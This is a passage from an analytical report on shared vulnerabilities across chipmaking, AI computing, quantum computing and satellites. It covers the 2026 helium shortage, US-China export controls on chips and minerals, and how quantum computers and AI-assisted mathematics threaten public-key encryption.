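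Much of this evidence comes from chipmakers, which have good reason to reassure customers and investors. But a serious stoppage at TSMC would have been hard to hide, and Yicai reported in October that the company's quarterly profit had reached a record. The shortage of AI chips began before the war, so it isn't evidence of a helium problem either.

Some companies got less helium than they wanted. Polar Semiconductor said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. The realpriceofrisk post says South Korean chipmakers began rationing in March, although their industry association called short-term supplies sufficient. The Standard's *China temporarily bans helium exports as US Iran tensions flare again* (2026) reports that shortages disrupted companies in several countries, including China. A company disrupted by late deliveries and higher bills can still finish its chips on time.

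The effect on rockets and quantum laboratories is much less certain. Press accounts of the shortage mention no delayed launches or idle quantum computers, but they mostly concern chipmakers, so they are weak evidence that there were none. China still launched two batches of communications satellites in November, four months after it banned helium exports. Other launches may have been delayed, and university laboratories may have had to warm up their equipment because a helium delivery did not come.

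### Why the chipmakers kept running

In March some forecasters expected much worse. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* described fabs as "weeks away from feeling it". Kgasago expected meaningful constraints on chip production if the disruption lasted through the summer, and it lasted longer than that. Hutcheson (2026) predicted in an analyst's note at the end of March, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, that the effect on chip sales would most likely be a "nothing burger" because the industry's supply managers had always reacted quickly. His forecast has so far been more accurate.

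Stored helium explains much of the difference. Liquid helium cannot be stored for long, but gas companies can keep helium gas for years in underground salt caverns. In July 2025 the gas company Linde opened one in Beaumont, Texas, that can hold more than 85 million cubic metres, about half a year of world demand. A rival, Air Products, drew on its own cavern there to supply customers after the Qatari shutdown. Samsung and SK Hynix had also started 2026 with enough helium to last until at least June.

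A Moody's analyst quoted by Petroni and Orru said that chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium and that the caverns hold enough to supply them for more than a year. A quarter of 170 million cubic metres is about 43 million. Without Qatar, the world would have been short of about 49 million a year, so the caverns could have filled the gap for roughly ten months. They did not have to fill all of it, because Qatar restarted some production and some buyers must have used less because prices were high.

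The American export figures also suggest that suppliers used a lot of stored helium. Exports rose by 70% after the war began, according to CFi.CN. If that refers to volume, the increase is about 27 million cubic metres a year on top of the 38 million exported in 2025, which would cover more than half the gap. American production had hardly grown in the two years before, so most of the extra helium probably came from storage. Suppliers cannot draw on storage indefinitely, and CFi.CN reports doubts about how long the United States can keep supplying Asia.

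Chipmakers were better placed than other buyers because they could afford almost any price. At the USGS base price, the chip industry's 43 million cubic metres of helium cost about $500 million a year. Tripling the price would add about $1 billion, less than 2% of what TSMC alone plans to invest in 2026. Akimitsu's test of input costs suggests that a chipmaker loses far more by running out of helium than by paying three times as much for it.

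Gas companies also give some customers priority in a shortage. Chan reports that chipmaking and medicine come first. This helped fabs but did not increase the supply of helium, so some lower-priority customers had to go without.

Recycling seems to have contributed less. Goodin writes that American users seldom recycle helium in large-volume applications, although closed-loop systems are becoming more common. Fabs can recover some of the helium they use for cooling but almost none of what they use to find leaks. No figures show that recycling grew enough in 2026 to offset much of the loss.

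Companies had practice from earlier shortages. By the realpriceofrisk post's count, there had been five major ones in twenty years. South Korean chipmakers had begun looking for more suppliers after a shortage in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two week clock*. But they still bought about 65% of their helium from Qatar when the war began, so the stocks and the American gas probably mattered more than any earlier diversification.

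### One shared failure or several unequal ones?

Helium is a shared vulnerability because a long enough shortage could harm chipmaking, rocket launches and some quantum research at once. The evidence from 2026 does not show a common-cause failure, since no two of these technologies are known to have failed. The same loss of helium also left the three fields in very different positions.

| Technology | Main use of helium | If deliveries stopped | Position as a buyer |
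|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Cooling wafers, carrying gases, finding leaks | Production would stop once stocks ran out | Very strong |
| AI computing | New chips, and some sealed hard drives | Existing data centres would keep running | Strong, through chipmakers |
| Quantum computing | Very low temperatures, for some modalities | Sealed machines would run until a leak or repair | Probably weak |
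| Satellite communications | Preparing and pressurising rockets | Satellites in orbit would keep working | Varies by launch company |

Chipmakers have the greatest need for a constant supply of helium and are also the best able to secure it. A small quantum laboratory might use only a few hundred litres of liquid helium a year but have no long-term contract and no helium stored in a cavern. A shortage is therefore more likely to harm buyers with little money or priority, where the harm attracts less attention. An analyst who looked only at how much helium each technology uses would miss this and expect chipmakers to suffer most.

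The war threatened other supplies that chipmakers need besides helium. Kgasago notes that Taiwan buys about a third of its LNG from Qatar, and Taiwan burns much of its LNG to generate electricity. The strikes on Ras Laffan therefore endangered both the helium and the power that fabs use. South Korea buys 90% of its imported bromine, another chipmaking material, from Israel. Seoul put 14 materials and types of equipment under review because of their exposure to the region. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) modelled the wider gas shock in *Estimating the cascading global impacts of gas disruptions in Qatar* and found losses across Asian industry. Fabs use these supplies for unrelated purposes, but the same war threatened them all because they came from the same region, and a company with a full store of helium would still have stopped in a long power cut.

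The response to the shortage has created a similar link. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan now all depend more on American helium, much of it stored in or shipped through the same part of Texas. This is safer than depending on a war zone, but a hurricane on the Gulf Coast or an American export restriction could affect all three.

### Had earlier assessments flagged the risk?

The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) put helium on a list of critical minerals in 2018, but later lists omitted it because the domestic supply seemed secure, according to St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*. The Interior Department, which includes the USGS, added ten minerals in its 2025 list, but helium was not among them.

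The Energy Department had excluded helium from its own list of critical materials for another reason. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Energy Department Finalizes Critical Materials List*, the department considered only materials that end up in a finished product. Helium cools a chip during manufacture but is not part of it. The same rule would exclude many of the chemicals and gases that a fab cannot work without.

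The USGS was right about American supply. The United States is the world's largest helium producer and a net exporter, and it had enough in 2026. But most advanced chips that American companies buy come from Taiwan, which had been getting a growing share of its helium from Qatar. To see that risk, an analyst would have had to trace the chips to Taiwan and check what its fabs import. A study of helium in the United States would have missed it, and so would a study of AI chips that didn't examine TSMC's suppliers.

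The government had also given up its own reserve. In 2013 Congress ordered the sale of the federal helium system in Texas, and the industrial gas company Messer completed the purchase in 2024. Private caverns largely filled the role of a public reserve in 2026, but their owners decided which customers to supply.

On 23 October 2026 the Energy Department added helium to its list after all. Audrey Robertson, an assistant secretary of energy, cited semiconductors, quantum computing and supercomputing among the reasons and said that helium "could be a single point of failure". Euronews' *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze* (2026) reports that Europe was also rushing to secure its own share. The listing makes more federal finance available to American producers and requires closer monitoring of supply, but it does not create a new stockpile. New production would reduce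 the risk to American AI companies only if enough of the helium reached the Asian fabs that make their chips.

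## How do governments turn shared inputs into leverage?

Qatar's helium plants stopped because of a war, but governments also cut off supplies on purpose. China presented its helium ban as protection for domestic buyers. For four years, China and the United States have restricted exports to hold each other back or win concessions, and many of the restricted inputs are used in more than one of the four technologies.

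### How a hub becomes a source of power

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why trade and finance tend to run through a few central points. It describes the world economy as a network of nodes, such as banks or factories, joined by ties. A newcomer usually gains most by connecting to a node that already has many ties, and the people running busy nodes learn faster because they handle more business. Over time, a few nodes become hubs that everyone else needs. TSMC grew in roughly this way, as each customer brought it experience and money for the next factory, which attracted more customers.

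Companies build these hubs for profit, but a government with legal authority over one can use it to cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or to observe what passes through (the panopticon effect). The second term comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. The United States searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

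A government also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies running the hub. SWIFT is in Belgium, but the European Union had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office and could not use the network as the Americans did. The United States could watch internet traffic that passed through American companies, but it had no legal means of making those companies shut other countries out. Some markets, such as oil, have no hub because there are too many sellers for one of them to control the supply.

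Farrell and Newman tested the theory on finance and the internet, but it also fits advanced chips well. Nearly every leading fab uses American design software and American tools, so US rules can cover chips that a Taiwanese company makes for a Chinese customer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the powers and staff to enforce those rules. It also learns who is buying what from the licence applications it receives.

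China's position in minerals fits the idea of a network hub less well. Farrell and Newman distinguish a hub from ordinary dependence on one supplier, and gallium looks more like ordinary dependence. China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, warns that commentators now call almost anything "weaponized". How analysts classify a dependence affects their forecast, because a buyer can escape a single supplier more easily than a whole network.

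China has, however, built the institutions the theory requires. In 2010 it held back rare earths from Japan without publishing an order. It passed an export control law in 2020 and later added detailed rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Those rules took effect on 1 December 2024, two days before China used them against the United States. Licence applicants must say who will use the material, and European companies have complained that Chinese officials ask for sensitive details of their products.

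Using leverage can weaken it. Drezner argues that a government that exploits its hub too often encourages others to find ways around it, and judges that the 2010 episode weakened China's power to coerce in the long run. Japan financed an Australian rare-earth company, Lynas, and over the next decade cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. But other countries benefited much less from the warning they got in 2010. China still refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, and The Straits Times credits its export controls with helping to make the United States back down in the trade war of 2025.

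Leverage probably lasts longer when the input is expensive to replace. Drezner notes that technologies needing huge fixed investments are harder to displace. American and Dutch control of EUV lithography should therefore outlast China's control of gallium, which aluminium producers in many countries could extract.

### From chip controls to mineral bans

The American rules of October 2022 set a numerical limit for AI chips. A chip needed a licence if it met two tests. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handled, had to reach 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 had a 600-gigabyte link, and its speed was just over the limit:

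624 × 8 = 4,992

Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. The United States closed this loophole a year later by dropping the link-speed test. The 2022 rules also restricted chipmaking tools and barred Americans from helping Chinese fabs make advanced chips.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences for AI chips and chipmaking tools | |
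| July 2023 | | Announces licences for gallium and germanium |
| October 2023 | Tightens the chip rules | Announces licences for graphite three days later |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and lists 140 more companies and other bodies | Bans gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States the next day |
| April 2025 | Announces steep tariffs | Requires licences for seven rare earths two days later |
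| September and October 2025 | Extends controls to subsidiaries of listed companies | Announces much wider rare-earth controls ten days later |
| November 2025 | Suspends the rule on subsidiaries | Suspends the October controls and the December 2024 ban |

The dates do not prove that each measure caused the next. The link is clearest in December 2024, when China imposed its ban within a day of the chip rules, and The Straits Times describes it as retaliation. The gallium licences of July 2023 came three days after the Netherlands published new limits on ASML's exports. The link is weaker for the rare-earth licences of April 2025. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) presents them as a response to American chip controls, but the new tariffs seem a more likely cause.

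China's October 2025 rules borrowed an American method. As Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains, the rules covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, much as US rules cover foreign chips made with American technology. They applied when Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of a product's value. China also said it would decide case by case whether to allow rare-earth exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for AI with possible military uses.

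Earlier that year, the United States had used chip technology to respond to China's controls on rare earths. In May, when China was slow to issue rare-earth licences, the United States told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to stop selling chip-design software to China. It lifted the order in early July as part of a deal that in effect exchanged rare-earth magnets for the software.

In December 2024, the United States restricted exports of stacked AI memory, and China responded by withholding gallium, which is used in radar amplifiers. These policies linked two products that have no physical connection. Petit and Lewis would call this a logical link, and no map of suppliers shows it. An American satellite builder that buys no AI chips could still lose access to a material because of a rule about AI chips.

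### What happened when the suspensions ran out

The suspensions of November 2025 were due to end a year later. China and the United States held a video call on 6 November 2026 (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026), and both extended the pause on 9 November. China kept its October 2025 rare-earth controls on hold until 10 January 2027 (Reuters, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, AsiaOne, 2026). It also continued to suspend a ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). The United States postponed its Affiliates Rule on subsidiaries until the same date (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

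A week later the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring companies to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The department sees a high risk that chips will reach China through these countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Data-centre operators also need a licence to offer large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027 and another 7% from smuggled chips. The rule could therefore cut off up to about 40% of China's advanced compute, if the United States can enforce it.

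Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. The ministry could have retaliated simply by letting its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony return automatically on 28 November. Instead, on 24 November, it suspended the ban for another two months, until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

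None of the suspensions lapsed, but other controls were never suspended. Exporters still need licences for gallium and germanium under China's 2023 rules and for seven rare earths under its April 2025 rules. The ban on dual-use exports to the American military remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

China responded to new chip rules within a day in 2024, but this time it waited. The Straits Times suggests that President Xi wants calm relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027, that he hopes to settle disputes with President Trump directly, and that waiting lets him see how strictly the United States enforces the rule before responding. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told the newspaper that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch". It has at least two, because the rare-earth and gallium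 suspensions end 17 days apart and China could let one lapse while keeping the other in reserve.

### Where the minerals go

Gallium has no deposits of its own and is a trace by-product of aluminium ore, while germanium comes mostly from zinc ore and coal ash. Akimitsu puts the country-level HHI for gallium production at nearly 9,800, about what results when one country has a 99% share (99² = 9,801). For every mineral with published reserves in that study, deposits are spread over more countries than refining is. China dominates gallium production because it built the refineries, and other countries could build them too.

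Gallium nitride handles more power than older radar materials, so a radar of the same size can detect objects farther away. It is also used in efficient power converters, from phone chargers to server power supplies. Germanium is transparent to infrared light, so it is useful for the lenses of thermal cameras and night sights. A little germanium in the core of an optical fibre also helps keep the light inside.

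AI processors need very little gallium or germanium. Their circuits are silicon and contain practically no gallium. Fabs grow thin layers of silicon-germanium in some advanced transistors, and TSMC's 2-nanometre process uses such layers as temporary spacers. But a layer 30 nanometres thick across a whole wafer would contain only a few thousandths of a gram of germanium, although the process wastes more. Akimitsu's score for gallium is correct, but including it in a study of AI supply may mislead readers about how much gallium AI chips need.

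The equipment around the processors is more exposed to Chinese export controls. Data centres send information between servers as light, and many of the lasers they use contain indium phosphide, which China began requiring licences to export in February 2025. AXT, an American company that makes indium phosphide wafers in China, has reported lower sales than it expected because export permits came slowly. This control probably affects AI computing more directly than any other Chinese control on materials.

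| Input under Chinese control | AI data centres | Quantum computers | Satellites and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Some power supplies and lasers | Lasers for some kinds of atom | Amplifiers, solar cells, radar |
| Germanium | Traces in transistors, optical fibre | Optical fibre | Solar cells, infrared lenses |
| Indium phosphide | Lasers between servers | Some photonic designs | Some laser links |
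| Terbium | Isolators in some optical links | Isolators for powerful lasers | Laser weapons, magnets |
| Gadolinium and holmium | Not needed | Pulse-tube coolers | Minor uses |

Quantum computing has attracted little attention in this dispute, but it may be quite exposed because of its pulse-tube coolers. China's April 2025 licensing rules cover gadolinium, and its suspended October 2025 rules cover holmium. If the suspension ends in January, the two Japanese companies that supply the coolers' heat-storing compounds could need Chinese permission for both metals, unless they have stocks or another source. The suspended rules also cover ytterbium, which some trapped-ion computers use as qubits, though each machine needs only a tiny amount.

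### Prices, smuggling and new refineries

Gallium cost less than $300 a kilogram in Europe before China announced its licences and about $700 by mid-2025. Germanium rose from just over $1,000 at the start of 2023 to almost $5,000 in September 2025, according to the price-reporting agency Fastmarkets. Buyers inside China paid less than half as much for either metal.

These increases sound serious, but the sums are small. The United States uses about 19 tonnes of gallium a year:

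19,000 kg × $300 = $5.7 million
19,000 kg × $700 = $13.3 million

An extra $7.6 million matters little to companies that make radars and satellites. Running out of gallium would hurt them much more, but no large American user is known to have stopped production. The rare-earth licences did more visible damage, because car factories use far more of these metals and keep small stocks of magnets. Ford, for example, closed a Chicago plant for a week in May 2025.

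Some banned material reached the United States through other countries. The best evidence concerns antimony, a metal used in flame retardants and ammunition. US customs records show imports of 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined. Thailand and Mexico had also become two of the largest buyers of Chinese antimony. The trade data cannot show which shipments broke Chinese law, but the pattern is hard to explain without re-exports.

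AI chips were smuggled in the other direction, into China. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had been smuggled in the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors said they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. CNAS's wide range suggests that nobody knows how well the export controls work. The controls also cost the country that imposes them. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion in 2025 after the US government restricted the H20, a chip it had designed for China under the earlier rules.

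Both countries are building replacements, as Drezner's argument predicts. With support from the American, Japanese and Australian governments, Alcoa plans to extract up to 100 tonnes of gallium a year at a refinery in Western Australia, about five times what the United States uses. Korea Zinc plans a $7.4 billion smelter in Tennessee that would produce gallium and germanium among other metals, with the first output due in 2029. China has invested heavily in its own chip industry. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine, but that the machine had not yet made working chips.

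New gallium refineries need high prices, which China can also influence. Producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making gallium in the 2010s, when cheap Chinese metal filled the market. An export ban encourages competitors by raising the price, but suspending it could lower the price and deter investors. Governments that want a second source may therefore have to guarantee its sales for years, even when Chinese gallium is plentiful.

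Allies can also turn away from a hub, and Farrell and Newman considered this a greater danger to American power than resistance from rivals. In June 2026 the United States told Anthropic that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced AI models to any foreigner. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the company switched the models off for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries cannot afford to train models that match the leading ones, but can run open models on their own computers and negotiate guarantees of access. That would weaken American leverage without ending it, since most of those computers would still contain Nvidia chips.

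### The Nexperia dispute

The Affiliates Rule also contributed to a dispute over some of the world's cheapest chips. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and owned by Wingtech of China, makes diodes and transistors that often cost a few cents each and go into almost every kind of electronic equipment. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. On 29 September 2025 the Affiliates Rule extended that restriction to companies at least half owned by listed firms, including Nexperia.

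The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, citing serious management failings and a risk that Europe would lose the company's technology. A Dutch court suspended the chief executive, who had founded Wingtech. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to win an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

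On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operation from exporting. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of its products to Dongguan, China, for packaging, so customers everywhere began to run short. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico and cut it elsewhere in North America. China began to grant exemptions in November, after Trump and Xi met, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. Nexperia's European and Chinese operations were still fighting over wafers and payments in 2026.

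Several other companies make similar parts, so Nexperia would not have looked like a chokepoint on the HHI. But carmakers have to test a replacement before using it, which takes months. Most of the reported losses were in the car industry, but AI servers, satellite terminals and the control electronics of quantum computers contain the same kinds of components. An analyst who followed only the most advanced chips would have had no reason to look at a packaging plant in Dongguan.

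### Why past frequency is a poor guide

Counting past cases is a poor way to estimate the risk of an export ban, because a government chooses what to withhold. Before 2023, China had not used gallium exports as leverage, so a count of past cases would have put the risk near zero, even though China's growing share of production was making a ban more attractive.

A simple model with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose that an attacker compares three inputs by the damage a ban would do, minus what the ban would cost the attacker in lost sales and in customers who never return:

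| Input | Damage to the target | Cost to the attacker | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attacker always chooses A, so the historical record contains no attack on B. The target then builds a stockpile that reduces the damage from losing A to 4. An analyst who relied on the record would expect losses from the next attack to fall from 10 to 4. But attacking A would now bring a net gain of only 2, so the attacker switches to B and does 8 units of damage, which means the stockpile reduces losses by 2 units rather than the expected 6.

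The attacker also chooses the moment, often in response to something the target has done. The risk of a gallium ban was much higher on 2 December 2024, when the United States published its chip rules, than it had been a month earlier. But the ban did not return after the new chip rule of November 2026. Two cases with opposite results are too few to estimate a probability, and the relations between two presidents may have mattered more than anything an analyst could count. Analysts can, however, find out which cut-offs would harm the target most and the attacker least. Officials drafting a chip rule can also check, before they publish it, how much gallium their country's radar and satellite builders have in stock.

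## How do AI and quantum computing threaten the encryption that all these systems use?

Chipmakers, data centres, quantum laboratories and satellite operators mostly rely on encryption based on the same two mathematical problems. If somebody found a quick way to solve them, encryption could fail everywhere at once. An attacker would not need to control a supply, as a government must to cut off gallium. Quantum computing and AI could each help an attacker to solve these problems.

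### Keys and signatures

The older kind of encryption uses one secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. The usual method, AES, is fast and strong, but the two sides must somehow share the key first. Public-key encryption, which dates from the 1970s, solves this by giving each user a pair of keys. Anyone may use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the owner's private key can decrypt it.

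RSA, the best-known system, works even with numbers small enough to check by hand. The owner picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with the exponent 3. The private key is 7, which is easy to calculate for anyone who knows the two primes. To send the number 4:

sender: 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33
owner: 31⁷ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33

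An eavesdropper who sees 31 would have to factor 33 into 3 × 11 to find the private key. That is easy with 33, but the product in a typical real key has more than 600 digits. Elliptic-curve cryptography serves the same purpose but uses a different mathematical problem and much shorter keys. In practice, two computers use either system to agree on an AES key, a step called key exchange, and then encrypt everything else with AES.

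A digital signature uses the keys in the opposite order. The owner applies the private key to a short fingerprint of a file, and anyone can check the result with the public key. With the keys above, a fingerprint of 5 gives the signature 14, and 14³ leaves a remainder of 5. If someone alters the file, its fingerprint changes and the check fails.

| Technology | What key exchange keeps secret | What signatures protect |
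|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designs on their way to the foundry | Firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip |
| AI data centres | Customers' data, models in transit | Software updates, the identity of each server |
| Quantum computers | Programs and results sent through the cloud | Control software |
| Satellites | Customers' traffic, links between ground sites | Terminal software, some onboard updates |

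Many chipmakers permanently embed a public key in each processor so that attackers cannot substitute their own. But if the signature method is broken, the manufacturer cannot replace the key either.

An attack on the satellite company Viasat in February 2022 suggests what forged updates could do. Russian attackers entered a management network through a badly configured login system and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere. German operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. The attackers didn't have to break any encryption, but someone who could forge signatures might do similar damage to any device that accepts updates, without needing a configuration mistake to get in.

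### What a large quantum computer could break

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could quickly solve the mathematical problems behind both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large enough machine could therefore work out private keys from public ones, which would let its owner read key exchanges and forge signatures.

A quantum computer would weaken AES much less. The best known general quantum method needs roughly the square root of the number of guesses, so finding a 256-bit key would take about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶. At a billion billion steps a second, that would still take about ten trillion years. Fingerprint functions such as SHA-2 also resist quantum attacks well. If a satellite operator loads a secret AES key before launch and protects its commands with that key, a quantum computer poses little threat to that link.

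Researchers have cut their estimates of the machine required several times, mostly by finding better algorithms and error correction:

| Date | Researchers | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Gidney and Ekerå | 2,048-bit RSA | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | Gidney | 2,048-bit RSA | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| March 2026 | Google | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
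| March 2026 | Caltech and Oratomic | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 neutral atoms | Days |

These estimates are for machines that nobody has built, and each assumes an error rate and speed. The neutral-atom estimate needs far fewer qubits partly because it allows more time and uses a more demanding kind of error correction. Still, an analyst who tracked only the growth of quantum hardware would have missed the fall in the estimated amount of hardware needed. Elliptic curves, which designers chose for their short keys, are also the easier target.

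Post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary chips, replaces these problems with others that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. They include ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. The security of both depends on the difficulty of finding the point nearest to a given position in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions.

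### What AI has found

Building a quantum computer takes years of visible engineering, but a mathematical discovery that weakens cryptography requires no new machine and may stay secret until its finder discloses it. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a future US post-quantum signature standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, while the model took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery did no harm. It arguably showed the review process working, although the model that helped find the weakness did not exist when that process began.

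On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, all produced by an internal model. One describes a new quantum attack on some structured lattices, the family used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company had shown the results to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, and their assessment, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), came out the same day. Against the current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. Breaking even the smallest versions using the new attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number that itself far exceeds the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

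The result matters for the longer term because it means that enlarging a structured lattice in one particular way adds less quantum security than cryptographers had believed. Designers enlarge ML-KEM and ML-DSA differently, by adding components of a fixed size. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon and considers it an open question whether the improvements will extend to these standards. Other parts of Anthropic's work strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but give attackers less to exploit. Ryan (2026) also concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

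On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also told organisations to speed up their move to those standards.

A day earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had called for a faster switch because of other discoveries, which affect "some cryptography currently in use". On 3 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) corrected many readers' assumption that the NSA meant the lattice papers. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

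Two days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

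Nobody has officially named the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what informed people have said. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and received a briefing, advised assuming that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably much weaker than experts thought, and that attackers can exploit this without a quantum computer. The guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, which fits his inference but doesn't prove it. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories.

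AI companies gain attention from announcements like these, and outsiders cannot check the secret findings. But the NSA and the NCSC have no obvious reason to exaggerate a flaw in systems that their own governments use. It is also worrying that two companies found weaknesses independently, because a third could find them too and might not report them.

### Traffic recorded today

An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when the means become available. The NSA says that adversaries are already doing this, in the press release reproduced by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Michele Mosca, a Canadian cryptographer, expressed the danger as a simple inequality. An organisation has a problem if:

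years the data must stay secret + years needed to switch > years until an attacker can break the encryption

Suppose a chipmaker finishes switching to quantum-resistant encryption at the end of 2031, and its process secrets stay valuable for ten years. Messages it sends just before the switch must stay secret until the end of 2041, so a quantum computer that can break the old encryption in 2040 could expose secrets that are still valuable. Anyone who already knows how to exploit a mathematical weakness in that encryption may be able to read the messages almost immediately.

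Satellite traffic is especially easy to record because a satellite's beam can cover a whole country or more, and anyone inside it with a suitable dish can listen unnoticed. Storing the recordings is also cheap. A link running at a gigabit a second carries about 3.9 million gigabytes a year, which would fit on roughly $120,000 of hard disks at $30 a terabyte. Military and diplomatic traffic may stay sensitive for decades, whereas a stolen AI model could be out of date within a year or two.

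Some satellite operators send data without encryption, and new algorithms would not help them until they started using it. In 2025 researchers at the University of California San Diego and the University of Maryland used about $800 of equipment to pick up phone calls, text messages and some military data, all unencrypted, from high-orbit satellites.

Signatures carry less of this risk, because someone who learns to forge them in 2035 cannot use them to install false firmware in 2027. Organisations can therefore usually replace key exchange before signatures, except in hardware that will still trust the same fixed public key in 2035.

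### Why satellites are a hard case

A large communications satellite often works for 15 years or longer. One ordered in 2027 and launched in 2030 may still be in use in 2045, well after every government deadline for replacing today's public-key encryption. Engineers cannot replace its chips after launch. Its radiation-hardened processor may be decades behind those on the ground, and engineers are reluctant to change its software because a mistake could leave the satellite unable to receive further commands.

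Post-quantum keys and signatures also take up more space:

| Item | Elliptic curve | Post-quantum standard |
|---|---|---|
| Public key for key exchange | 32 bytes | 1,184 bytes (ML-KEM-768) |
| Signature | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes (ML-DSA-44) |

An extra two kilobytes mean nothing on a broadband link, but some satellite channels are very slow. Galileo, Europe's navigation system, broadcasts data that lets receivers check that its signals are genuine. This scheme relies partly on an elliptic-curve signature, and each satellite has only about 20 bits a second for it:

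64 × 8 ÷ 20 ≈ 26 seconds
2,420 × 8 ÷ 20 = 968 seconds, or about 16 minutes

A receiver can combine pieces from several satellites, and a more compact signature would help, but Galileo's engineers can't simply replace the old standard with the new one. Any change would also have to reach receivers already in cars, phones and telecoms equipment.

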